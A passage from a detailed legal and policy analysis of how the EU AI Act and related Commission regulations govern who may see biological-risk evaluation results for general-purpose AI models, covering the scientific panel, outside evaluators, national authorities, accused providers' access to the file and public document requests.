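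At least two members have a substantial background in the field. Jassi Pannu is a physician and assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Jassi Pannu, MD* lists publications on the dangerous capabilities of biological AI models and on the governance of biological data. According to Biohub's *Jassi Pannu*, she also leads research on new ways to test the safety of such models. Her expertise is close to what a rapporteur on a biological evaluation would need.

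Cassidy Nelson is also a doctor. She worked on communicable diseases in Australia and helped lead the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before becoming head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank (*CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*). When she was appointed, she was writing a doctoral thesis on detecting pandemics caused by new pathogens.

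Other members may have relevant experience, but a biological task needs a rapporteur and usually two contributors, so the panel could quickly run short of specialists. Article 7 could make the shortage worse. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model and concludes that this could affect their impartiality on a panel task, it must give that task to someone else.

### Security clearance for members from outside the EU

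At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the other members of the European Economic Area. The remaining fifth, up to 12 members, can come from anywhere. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) described the four-fifths as coming from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland, but the Regulation does not count Swiss nationals towards that share.

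The Commission's list gives one nationality for each panel member, and 11 of the 60 are from outside the EU and EEA, including Pannu, a Canadian, and Nelson, an Australian. Their nationality would matter if the AI Office classified a biological annex at CONFIDENTIAL or above, because readers would then need a security clearance.

The usual procedure for authorising access to classified information does not fit members of the scientific panel. *Personnel Security*, a chapter of the European Commission's decision on classified information, sets out a procedure for the Commission's own officials, other staff and seconded national experts. Panel members are not staff. The country of a staff member's nationality carries out the investigation, but Pannu and Nelson would have no member state to do this unless they also hold an EU nationality. Temporary authorisation does not solve the problem, since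 the Commission must first consult the person's member state of nationality.

A narrower route is open to people from outside the Commission, who may attend a classified meeting if they show proof of clearance. The chapter defines a clearance as a statement by a member state's authority after an investigation, and the definition does not require the person to be a citizen of that state. A Canadian who had lived in Germany for years might therefore be able to get a clearance there if German law allowed it. This would be harder for someone who lives and works in the United States. The chapter does not provide for accepting a clearance from a non-EU government.

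The European Commission's *General Provisions* contain more detailed rules, which refer to an "individual" who needs CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET information to do a task for the Commission. This could include a panel member, who would still need authorisation from the Commission's security authority.

EU rules give panel members from outside the EU no dependable way to get security clearance, although they do not expressly prohibit it. If the AI Office classified biological transcripts as CONFIDENTIAL, it might exclude the two members best qualified to interpret them. Classifying the transcripts as RESTRICTED would avoid this, because that level requires no clearance.

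### Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission

An Article 92 expert can produce new findings by testing the model, while a panel member who has obtained a document can read only what the provider wrote in it. Articles 2 to 4 of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's rules on evaluations and fining proceedings, govern these experts.

The Commission can select experts through a public call and keep a standing list from which it appoints them without a further procedure. It can also hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

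When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with others, any earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. A strict ban on provider contracts could exclude many capable biological evaluators, since providers are among their main customers. The list of factors implies that an "expert" can be an organisation, because an individual has no shared ownership or management.

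Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or access to them. The expert must maintain appropriate protocols throughout the appointment and comply with Article 339. The Regulation also extends to these experts the duties in Article 78(2) to secure and delete data. But it sets no minimum standard for their protocols, even for biological evaluations.

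### Access to the model, and logging

The Commission's decision must specify what access the provider has to give and by when. The simplest form is an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The Commission may also ask for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect or change the model's state while it runs. It may request any access the provider's own employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

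Providers must also remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. In a test of biological risks, these constraints probably include the model's safeguards. If a model refuses every dangerous question, the evaluator learns how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. The Commission could therefore ask for a version with the safeguards off. The transcripts could be more hazardous than any in the provider's Model Report, and the evaluator would have them before anyone else.

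Access to weights creates a larger risk because a leak would release the model itself. The Regulation does not specify whether an evaluator would receive a copy or work with the weights on the provider's systems, so the Commission would have to settle this in each decision.

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider could use such logs to train its next model on the test questions. The logs would also put another copy of the hazardous prompts on systems the Commission does not control.

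But disabling the logs removes a safeguard against misuse. If someone stole an evaluator's login details and used the unrestricted model for a dangerous project, the provider might not notice. The provider would also have no record to help investigators trace a leak. The Regulation does not require the Commission or the expert to keep a separate log. The Commission could fix this by making its own secure log a condition of access, which would keep the questions from the provider while preserving evidence of who asked them.

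### The contractors for biological evaluations

The Commission had already hired outside help before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice for technical assistance, divided the work into six lots, one of them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. As the nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it leads the consortium that won this lot:

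| Organisation | Position | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Lead | AI safety research and adversarial testing |
| SecureBio | Consortium partner | Assessment of biological threats |
| SaferAI | Consortium partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Engineering of evaluations |

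Over three years, the consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to develop risk scenarios and thresholds, build evaluation tools, test models and brief the Commission on new risks. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation.

SecureBio has the main role in biology. According to SecureBio (2026), it will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones for threats that current tests do not cover. It will also compare models' results with those of human experts. The experts have to see the questions to answer them, so more people will see the questions, some of whom may work for neither the Commission nor the consortium.

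The tender notice describes the new tools as private to the Commission. This should keep the questions out of models' training data, but the contractors must still hold the questions and grading material during development. SecureBio also has an earlier contract for similar evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same specialists could work on both projects, and an agreement to keep the two sets of questions apart would not stop them from using what they learned on one project in the other.

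Article 78 and the Commission's security decisions bind the contractors, but the detailed rules on panel requests do not. The rules in Regulation 2026/1755 apply to a contractor only if the Commission appoints it to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission would not need to make that appointment for a test that used only a model's public version, so the contract would determine many of the practical safeguards for such a test.

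Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, also sits on the scientific panel. The panel's independence rule concerns ties to AI providers and does not prohibit ties to the Commission's contractors. The Commission must still consider conflicts of interest when it assigns panel tasks, for instance if the panel had to advise on evaluation methods the consortium had developed.

### CCIA Europe's objections and the final text

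The Commission consulted on a draft of Regulation 2026/1755 before adopting it in July 2026. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to much of the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (April 2026). The table compares the association's main points on evaluations with the final text.

| What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text | Met? |
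|---|---|---|
| API access as the preferred method, deeper access only as a last resort | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives but may include everything employees can reach | Mostly not |
| No power to disable logging | Power kept, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require | Mostly not |
| A formal way for providers to object to an expert | Providers may submit reasoned observations | Partly |
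| Protection against leaks when one expert evaluates competing providers | The Commission must consider earlier appointments; no ban | Partly |
| Mandatory security protocols, verified by the Commission | The Commission must assess protocols before appointment; experts must maintain them | Mostly |
| Strict deletion at the end of an expert's contract | Experts must delete data once they no longer need it | Mostly |
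| No direct appointment of panel members; open procurement for all experts | Direct appointment kept; procurement is one option | No |

The Commission thus accepted more of CCIA Europe's points on how experts handle data than on how much access they get. The association had complained that the draft disregarded Article 78(2), and the final text applies that paragraph to experts. The Commission may have added this provision late, since it is in paragraph 4 of Article 3, which Article 3(6) wrongly cites for providers' observations. Those are in paragraph 5.

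The right to submit observations is limited, because the Commission may end an expert's appointment on this ground only if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. A provider that reasonably suspects an expert of having ties to a competitor, but cannot prove it, would probably fail to get the appointment ended. The criteria concern expertise and independence, so a provider worried about how an expert stored biological transcripts would have to raise this separately. The Commission may dismiss an expert for inadequate confidentiality measures, but the Regulation gives providers no formal role in that decision.

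CCIA Europe argued that the power to have logging disabled conflicts with providers' duty under Article 55 to keep their models secure, and that other laws may require providers to keep logs. It suggested controlled evaluation environments that would protect the Commission's questions while leaving logging on. The association was mainly defending its members' commercial interests, but its argument is at least as strong for a biological evaluation, where misuse of access could harm people outside the company.

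CCIA Europe objected to appointing panel members as evaluators, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. Its point about impartiality was stronger, since a member who had voted for an alert about a model might find it hard to judge the same model neutrally. Article 7 of Regulation 2025/454 requires the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's current panel work, but not whether earlier panel work would compromise the evaluation. Still, appointing a panel member who has already read the provider's biological file would avoid showing it to another outsider.

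## Sharing with national authorities and the AI Board

No national authority automatically receives a Model Report. An authority that wants information about a model usually has to ask for it and show why it needs it. Article 74 gives some authorities "full access" to documentation and training data, but only for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

The table lists the main routes, based on the European Commission's rules for the scientific panel and the amended Act as reproduced by Osborne Clarke.

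| Route | Trigger | Time limit | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice (Article 55) | The provider considers a copy appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The notice |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | The authority asks the provider | None specified | The documentation, including evaluation results |
| Model information (Article 75(3)) | The authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it | 30 days | Whatever the AI Office considers relevant |
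| Commission action (Article 88(2)) | The authority needs the Commission's powers over models for its own tasks | None specified | No guaranteed documents |
| Panel support (Regulation 2025/454, Article 14) | The authority needs expert help with market surveillance | Two weeks for the AI Office to decide | Help from a rapporteur and two contributors |
| Fundamental-rights access (Article 77) | A fundamental-rights body needs documents for its mandate | "Without undue delay" | Documents from the market surveillance authority |

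### What arrives without a request

Of these routes, only the incident notice can bring an authority information it has not asked for.

The Digital Omnibus added several automatic transfers, but they concern AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not models. The main recipient is the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The Office must send this authority a copy of any request for information (but not the reply), tell it before an inspection, and promptly pass on "relevant information" about serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

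Many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so an Irish authority could learn about an incident in Portugal when the Portuguese authority did not. Under the ordinary rule in Article 73, the provider would report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred.

Article 75a(7) requires wider sharing when the AI Office appoints outside experts or auditors to help it monitor these AI systems. The Office must share the resulting information with "the relevant competent authorities of the Member States", and the paragraph sets no limit on the level of detail. The Office would normally assess a model's ability to help with dangerous biology through an Article 92 evaluation, which carries no such duty. But if it tested a chatbot and its underlying model together, it would have to decide which rule applied to the transcripts.

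National authorities can also produce hazardous findings themselves. Suppose a start-up sells a laboratory assistant built on another company's model, and a national authority finds that it gives dangerous help. If the problem extends beyond that country, Article 79 requires the authority to share its results with the Commission and every other member state. If the start-up fails to fix the problem and the authority restricts the product, the authority must send a second notification with "all available details". A cautious official would have to interpret that phrase in light of Article 78.

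### What authorities must ask for

Article 53 gives national authorities the most direct route by letting them ask the provider for its technical documentation without going through the AI Office. Since these authorities do not supervise models, a provider could reasonably question whether the results of a biological evaluation are "strictly necessary" for their work, as Article 78 requires.

Article 75(3) applies when an authority investigating a high-risk system has made "all appropriate efforts" to get information about the underlying model. The AI Office must then supply any information it considers relevant to the system's compliance with the Act. An authority investigating recruitment software might receive the results of bias tests, but it would have no use for transcripts about pathogens. The relevance of such transcripts could be harder to judge for a high-risk medical product. Authorities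 will probably rarely use this route before the postponed high-risk rules apply.

Article 88(2) lets an authority ask the Commission to use its own powers over a model, for example to demand documents or run an evaluation. The request must be necessary and proportionate to the authority's tasks. The article sets no deadline for a reply and gives the authority no right to see what the Commission finds.

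The Omnibus created a similar procedure, with firmer rules, for AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. The Office has four months to tell the country's single point of contact, which deals with the Commission on the country's behalf, whether it will act. If it acts, it must send periodic updates "without disclosing any confidential information". The Commission would probably be at least as careful with confidential information when handling a request about a model.

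A national authority that asks the scientific panel for help may have to show its files to three panel members, which could spread documents further. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity and the needs of other member states, and the authority may have to pay a fee. An authority that has a description of a biological test but no biologist on staff would have a clear reason to ask. But the request must relate to market surveillance under the Act, so one purely about a model's capabilities might not qualify.

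Article 77 extends access to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. If the market surveillance authority does not have the documents, it may have to request them from the provider. A body with no right of its own to a model's documentation could therefore prompt an authority to use its right under Article 53. In principle this could give these bodies broad access, but an equality body would struggle to show that it needed a pathogen evaluation to investigate discrimination. A data protection authority examining a leak of users' conversations might have a better case for seeing some dangerous exchanges. Article 78 also applies to whatever these bodies obtain.

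### What the AI Board learns

The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert, consult the Board before an evaluation, and tell the Board about measures under Articles 91 to 94, which range from requests for documents to withdrawal of a model. The duty to report these measures appears in the article on alerts, so it may cover only measures that follow an alert.

In addition, the Office must report regularly to the Board on the scientific panel's requests for provider documents and its decisions on them.

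None of these rules requires the Office to give the Board any provider documents. When reporting an alert, the Office could name the model, the type of risk and the measure it is considering. A report on the panel's requests could list the tasks and outcomes without quoting a provider's file. The rules are therefore most naturally read as calling for summaries, although none of them expressly forbids attaching a document.

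The Board may need more detail for its other work. Under Article 66, it gives the Commission opinions on qualified alerts and receives opinions on them from member states. A representative could hardly assess an alert about biological risk from the model's name alone. A description of the kinds of task involved should usually be enough, since the Board advises on policy and does not grade the model's answers.

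The Board may often receive this information in writing. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, but the Board's four meetings in 2026 are two to three months apart, according to the European Commission's list. Unless the Board holds a special meeting, the Office will have to send a written briefing to the 27 member states. Board members have received papers this way before. According to the Commission's minutes, they received the list of decisions in writing before a meeting in March 2025.

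AI Office staff attend Board meetings alongside the 27 national representatives but do not vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, attends as an observer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also take part as observers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Board can invite other people for particular topics.

Uuk reported that, at the meeting on 18 November 2026, leaders of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum discussed how their bodies could work together. The Forum represents companies, civil society and researchers, and two days earlier it had elected an executive of a Portuguese AI company as one of its co-chairs. That attendance is normal for a discussion of cooperation, but the Board would need a smaller session to discuss a confidential biological finding. The Board also works through sub-groups and may invite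 Forum representatives to them as observers.

At the same meeting, the Board endorsed new rules of procedure under which it will elect a chair for two years. Under the earlier rules (European Commission, 2024), the chair initially rotated every six months. The longer term should mean that fewer people hold the post with the closest contact to the AI Office.

### Does the Digital Omnibus shrink the circle?

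Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changes little for models themselves, because the Commission already supervised them alone. For products, it gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the administration of justice, as well as products such as medical devices and certain systems used by banks.

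A national authority therefore has less reason to investigate a large developer's own chatbot and request the model's documentation, so fewer authorities should hold these files in practice. The number legally entitled to receive them has not fallen as much, because the Omnibus left the right to documentation in Article 53 intact, widened Article 77 and added the automatic transfers. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigators from national authorities, who could see material that their own authority had never requested.

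### How many authorities there are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's public list included single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Three of the eight entries in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* were still pending a final national decision.

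There appears to be no official count for the end of 2026. The Future of Life Institute counted nine countries on 17 June that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had made partial progress, such as proposing a law, and six had designated no authority. Germany joined the first group when its implementing law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That makes ten, and other countries may have followed.

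Denmark's place among the ten is uncertain. The Institute cites a Danish law that designated three authorities from August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor. Both accounts could be right if the law covered only some of the AI Act's rules.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger figure, and counts another 208 fundamental-rights bodies. The 2,000 seem to include every body that checks product safety, since the examples include a Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Most will probably never handle a file on a general-purpose model because, as CMS notes, the Commission supervises those models. The figure for fundamental-rights bodies is more reliable, and the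 Institute's country entries add up to 213.

### Ireland, Italy and Germany

Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities, and according to the Institute all of them were existing bodies. The minister for enterprise was the single point of contact in June 2026, and the government planned to hand that role to a new National AI Office. A notice sent to Ireland could therefore pass through a ministry or coordinating office before reaching a specialist regulator. Ireland's Official Secrets Act 1963 makes it an offence to disclose official information without authority, and individual regulators may have further secrecy rules in their founding laws.

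Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency as its main market surveillance authority and single point of contact, though the financial regulators also have a role. The agency probably has more experience of protecting sensitive files and more staff with security clearance than a consumer or telecoms regulator. Article 326 of the Italian Penal Code punishes public officials who reveal official secrets.

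Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy networks among other things, has the central role there. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the German contact point as the sole contact for the Commission and its counterparts in other countries. Using one channel makes it easier to record what arrives, although other German authorities may still need copies. Section 353b of the German Criminal Code punishes officials whose disclosure of a secret endangers important public interests. That danger would be easier to prove for a biological transcript than for an ordinary trade secret.

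The AI Act does not require general security clearance for staff in any of the three countries. If the Commission classified a biological annex as CONFIDENTIAL, several bodies could need cleared staff under the Irish model. National freedom-of-information laws also differ.

Comparable staff figures are hard to obtain. Article 70 requires each authority to have enough permanent staff, with expertise that includes AI, cybersecurity and health and safety risks, but it sets no minimum number and does not mention biosecurity. Member states must report their resources to the Commission every two years, and the Commission passes the reports to the Board. The article does not require anyone to publish them.

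### National security remains with the member states

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

If a country's intelligence service tests a commercial model and finds that it gives serious help with a pathogen, the Act does not require the service to tell the AI Office or the Board. The country's representative on the Board could attend a discussion of the same model without mentioning the result.

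Information could also move in the other direction if a security service used national law to demand a model's documentation from the country's market surveillance authority. The authority would have to weigh its confidentiality duty under Article 78, but the government could argue that Article 2(3) prevents the Act from blocking the transfer. In that case, the AI Office might never learn that the service had a copy. The question is especially relevant in Italy, where the AI regulator already helps protect the country from cyberattacks.

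### How many bodies could hold one document

The estimates below count the Commission and authorities that the Act recognises, if they hold all or part of the document. They leave out the provider's representative, individual experts, contractors and security services.

| Document | Smallest plausible number | Largest plausible number |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | 1 | 28 |
| Incident notice | 1 | 55 |

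The smallest number is the same for both because a provider can send either document to the Commission alone. This is the normal procedure for a Model Report under the Code. An incident notice can go to the Commission alone if the provider considers no national copy appropriate, or if the incident did not clearly affect a particular member state.

The upper figure for the Model Report is 28, which counts the Commission and one authority in each of the 27 countries. The report would reach all of them only if the provider uses it as the part of its technical documentation that describes its evaluations, and every country requests it under Article 53 and can justify the request. This is unlikely, and most Model Reports will probably stay with the Commission or reach only a few national authorities. If only the ten countries with apparently complete designations made requests, the total would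 be 11.

The upper figure for an incident notice is based on an outbreak that causes serious harm in every member state. The provider notifies one authority in each country, which passes the notice to one specialist body, such as a medicines regulator. The notice therefore reaches 54 national bodies and the Commission. A country with as many authorities as Ireland could involve more of them, but few would have reason to read about how a model contributed to an outbreak.

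## Disclosure to accused companies, the public and foreign regulators

People who have no part in applying the Act can also lawfully obtain information about a model. A company facing a fine may see the Commission's evidence, which can include documents from its competitors. Members of the public can request documents that the Commission or a national authority holds. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU.

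### What an accused provider can see

A company's right to see the evidence against it, known as access to the file, comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Articles 8 and 9 of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's rules on evaluations and fining proceedings, set out how it works for providers of general-purpose models. The Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules appear to be untested, because the Commission does not seem to have sent any provider preliminary findings, the document that sets out a suspected breach.

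The provider gets access to documents once the Commission has sent the preliminary findings. It then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its own staff can see every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted.

The provider may name a limited number of external lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can see much more than the provider itself because they get access to all the documents on the file without redactions. These advisers must accept terms of disclosure set by the Commission. They may use the documents only for that case and related proceedings, and they may not show them to anyone who has not signed the terms, which normally rules out their client. The Commission decides how long access lasts and whether the advisers read the documents electronically or at its premises.

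The advisers may not work for the accused provider at the time the Commission sets the terms. If they join the provider, or another company in the same markets, within three years of the end of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

These precautions help keep trade secrets from competitors but protect hazardous information less well. Article 8 does not require background checks on advisers or set a minimum standard for storing the information, though the Commission could add some requirements through the terms. Article 8 also sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms.

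The Commission may withhold or redact a document even from the advisers, but only in exceptional circumstances. It must find that the likely harm to the party that supplied the document outweighs the document's importance for the accused provider's defence. Harm to the public is not part of this test.

### Objecting to disclosure

The Commission may ask a company whose documents are on the file to identify the confidential parts, justify each claim, and supply a redacted version with a short description of everything it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

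Hazardous material could easily lose its protection this way. Lawyers marking up a Model Report for trade secrets might leave a dangerous transcript unmarked, and the accused provider's staff could then receive it. The Commission would not be obliged to hand it over, because Article 9 allows, but does not require, it to treat unmarked information as non-confidential, and Article 78 still requires it to protect public security. But an official would have to recognise the danger without a marking. The short descriptions of redacted passages also need care, since a precise description could reveal which biological tasks a model does well.

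If the Commission rejects a claim of confidentiality or decides that there is an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company, which has one week to object. The Commission can overrule an objection in a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information, presumably to give the company time to ask the EU courts to intervene. If the company does not object in time, the Commission can disclose the information without a further decision.

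### A file with another laboratory's biological results

Suppose the Commission accuses Company A of testing its model too lightly for biological risk. To show what good testing looks like, an official adds to the file the Model Report of Laboratory B, which is not accused of anything. The report includes sample transcripts from biological evaluations.

If the preliminary findings mention the report, Company A's staff will receive a copy. They will also see the transcripts unless these count as "other confidential information", a term that Regulation 2026/1755 does not define. Article 9 protects the confidential information "of any natural or legal person", which suggests that the drafters meant to protect the information's owner. Laboratory B could still claim the transcripts as its own, because it produced them and has kept them secret. The term should also be read in line with Article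 78, which covers public security. The transcripts would probably qualify, so Company A's staff would see a redacted report.

This would not keep the transcripts from Company A's advisers, because the protection in Article 9 is subject to Article 8. Laboratory B would have to persuade the Commission that this was an exceptional case. It could argue that a leak would harm the laboratory itself by ruining its tests and damaging its reputation, but the much greater harm that a leak could do to other people would not count. The Commission might well conclude that signed terms of disclosure made a leak unlikely.

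Article 8(5) excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents of the Commission", the AI Board, the scientific panel, national authorities and certain other bodies from the right of access. The more natural reading is that this covers only the confidential information of the public bodies listed. It would protect a panel member's notes on Laboratory B's results but leave the results themselves on the file. If "confidential information" instead stood alone in that sentence, the exclusion would cover Laboratory B's transcripts and every other company's secrets, and there would be little point in the elaborate rules for outside advisers.

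Despite the exclusion, the Commission may disclose even the public bodies' own documents where it needs them to prove an infringement. If it relied on its own evaluation of Company A's model, it might have to reveal some of the test questions. The hazard would be modest because Company A could produce similar transcripts itself. However, the questions would be less useful for future tests, even though Article 8 forbids Company A to use them for anything except the proceedings.

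The Commission has several better ways to protect the transcripts:

- It could leave them off the file and cite only a description of Laboratory B's methods, provided that this did not hide evidence helpful to Company A.
- It could make the advisers read the biological annex at its premises, so that no copy left the building.
- It could give access to redacted documents under Article 8(11), although the stated purpose of that provision is to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden.
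- It could refuse access on the basis of Article 78, which ranks above an implementing regulation, but Company A might then claim that it had been denied a fair defence.

Once the transcripts are on the file, the best compromise is probably to allow them to be read only at the Commission's premises. A technical expert could check there whether Laboratory B's test was comparable, and most of the lawyers and economists would have no reason to open the annex.

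### CCIA Europe's objections

CCIA Europe thought the draft of these rules gave outsiders far too much access. It wanted access limited to people who needed the information, and stronger safeguards for source code and trade secrets. It also objected to letting the Commission decide for itself whether redactions were necessary, and called the one-week objection period too short for cases with many disputed documents.

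The case for wide access is that a company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. Laboratory B's report might show that its stricter test found nothing that Company A's test had missed, which would help Company A's defence. If Laboratory B or the Commission alone chose what to redact, Company A might never find out. Under Recital 4 of the Regulation, the Commission should therefore weigh, for each document, the right to be heard against the harm to the supplier.

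CCIA Europe, whose members could be on either side of such a dispute, asked for a stronger defence as well as more secrecy. It wanted accused providers to have at least four weeks to reply to preliminary findings. The Commission raised the minimum reply period from 14 days to 21 but kept the one-week objection period. Article 13 lets the Commission extend deadlines it has set itself, which do not seem to include deadlines fixed by the Regulation.

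A need-to-know limit would be an improvement for biological material. Article 8 does not distinguish between the advisers' roles, but an economist calculating a fine does not need transcripts about pathogens.

### The draft rules for AI systems

The Commission is preparing separate rules for the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus placed under its sole supervision. It published a draft on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers, much the same basic approach as for models.

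The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the safeguards on file access but called for stronger protection of third parties that give the Commission information. Laboratory B would be one of those third parties. The two sets of rules could also apply to the same findings, because a biological test of a chatbot is largely a test of the underlying model. A transcript could be placed in one file about the product and another about the model, each with its own group of advisers.

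### Requests from the public

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions have drawn up or received. The public can therefore request a Model Report even though a company wrote it. The rules of procedure of the European Commission (2024) extend the right to EU citizens and to any person or organisation based in a member state. The applicant signs no terms of disclosure, so when the Commission releases a document to one person, it in effect releases it to everyone.

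The Commission can withhold all or part of a document under the exceptions in Article 4 of that Regulation. Three of them matter most for biological findings. The table gives each one's share of all the exceptions the Commission applied in 2025, according to its *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026).

| Exception | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? | Share, first replies | Share, replies on review |
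|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | No | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Commercial interests | Yes | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | 8.0% | 21.5% |

The public-security exception is the most suitable one for withholding hazardous information. The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, even if the public would benefit from seeing it. The exception does not depend on a trade secret, a classification marking or an open investigation. Institutions also have wide discretion in applying such exceptions, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, observed in an inquiry about the drafting of the AI Act.

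A refusal to release transcripts that give real help with a dangerous agent should therefore survive a challenge. The Commission would find it hard to withhold a bare verdict on security grounds, and would have to rely on the need to protect commercial interests or an investigation instead. Task descriptions fall in between, and the outcome would depend on how well the Commission explained what an attacker could learn from them.

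In practice, the risk is that officials will redact documents poorly. In 2025, the Commission gave partial access to nearly half of the documents people requested, and more than half of the exceptions it applied at the first stage protected personal data. Officials so have plenty of practice at removing names. Recognising hazardous information in a technical annex takes different knowledge, and Regulation 1049/2001 does not require them to consult an expert such as a biologist.

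### Presumptions of confidentiality

The EU courts allow institutions such as the Commission to presume that disclosing certain categories of document would harm a protected interest, and so to refuse access without assessing each document. An applicant can try to rebut the presumption or show an overriding public interest in disclosure. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* traces the presumption to judgments including *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* and *Agrofert*, and notes that the courts have accepted it for antitrust and merger cases.

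In December 2024 the Commission adopted a list of such categories, including procedures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Privacy International objected that no court had recognised a presumption for that law. It also quoted internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access to some other categories even where courts have "not (yet)" established a presumption. The environmental group ClientEarth took the Commission to court over the new rules in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

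The entries Privacy International describes do not include the AI Act, but the Commission would probably reason by analogy, as it did for a report from the social media company X. In September 2023 a journalist asked for the report, which was X's first assessment of the risks its platform created. The Commission refused, and in 2024 it relied on a general presumption. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that the report had become part of its case file, that professional secrecy applied, and that its investigations of platforms resembled competition cases. Most of these arguments could also be made about a Model Report.

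The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration, mainly because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, with some redactions. X therefore could not reasonably expect the whole report to stay secret. The Commission had rejected her recommendation to assess the report individually, and her decisions are not binding. By the time she closed the case in May 2026, X had published a redacted version.

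Her main argument would be weaker for a Model Report. The Code of Practice requires at most a public summary, so a company can reasonably expect the full report to remain confidential. But she also held that an institution must assess a document itself rather than simply rely on its author's view. The Commission had complained that this would force it to decide which passages might undermine public security. The Commission ought to be able to make that decision for a biological annex, because the provider's redactions may protect only its own business.

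A presumption against disclosure would protect transcripts from careless redaction, but it would also hide verdicts that the public could use to judge whether a provider released a dangerous model. The Ombudsman cited the pace of AI development in describing a growing public interest in timely information about risks. Releasing only the verdicts would serve that interest better than withholding everything, provided someone with the right expertise did the redacting.

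### Requests for AI Office documents so far

No request for a Model Report or a biological evaluation appears to have become public. Requests for other, more ordinary documents about the AI Act have had mixed results.

AsktheEU's *AI Act presentation* (2025) shows that in 2025 the Commission released slides in which the AI Office had explained to members of the European Parliament how the Act interacts with other laws. A larger request, made by a researcher in December 2025, took much longer. He asked for documents on the drafting of the Code of Practice, including lists of participants and submissions on systemic risk. The correspondence on AsktheEU shows that the Commission extended its deadline, missed the new one, and in February 2026 asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. He replied that this limit had no basis in EU legislation and would leave him too little to study. The Commission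 later sent three more replies with 17 attachments in total.

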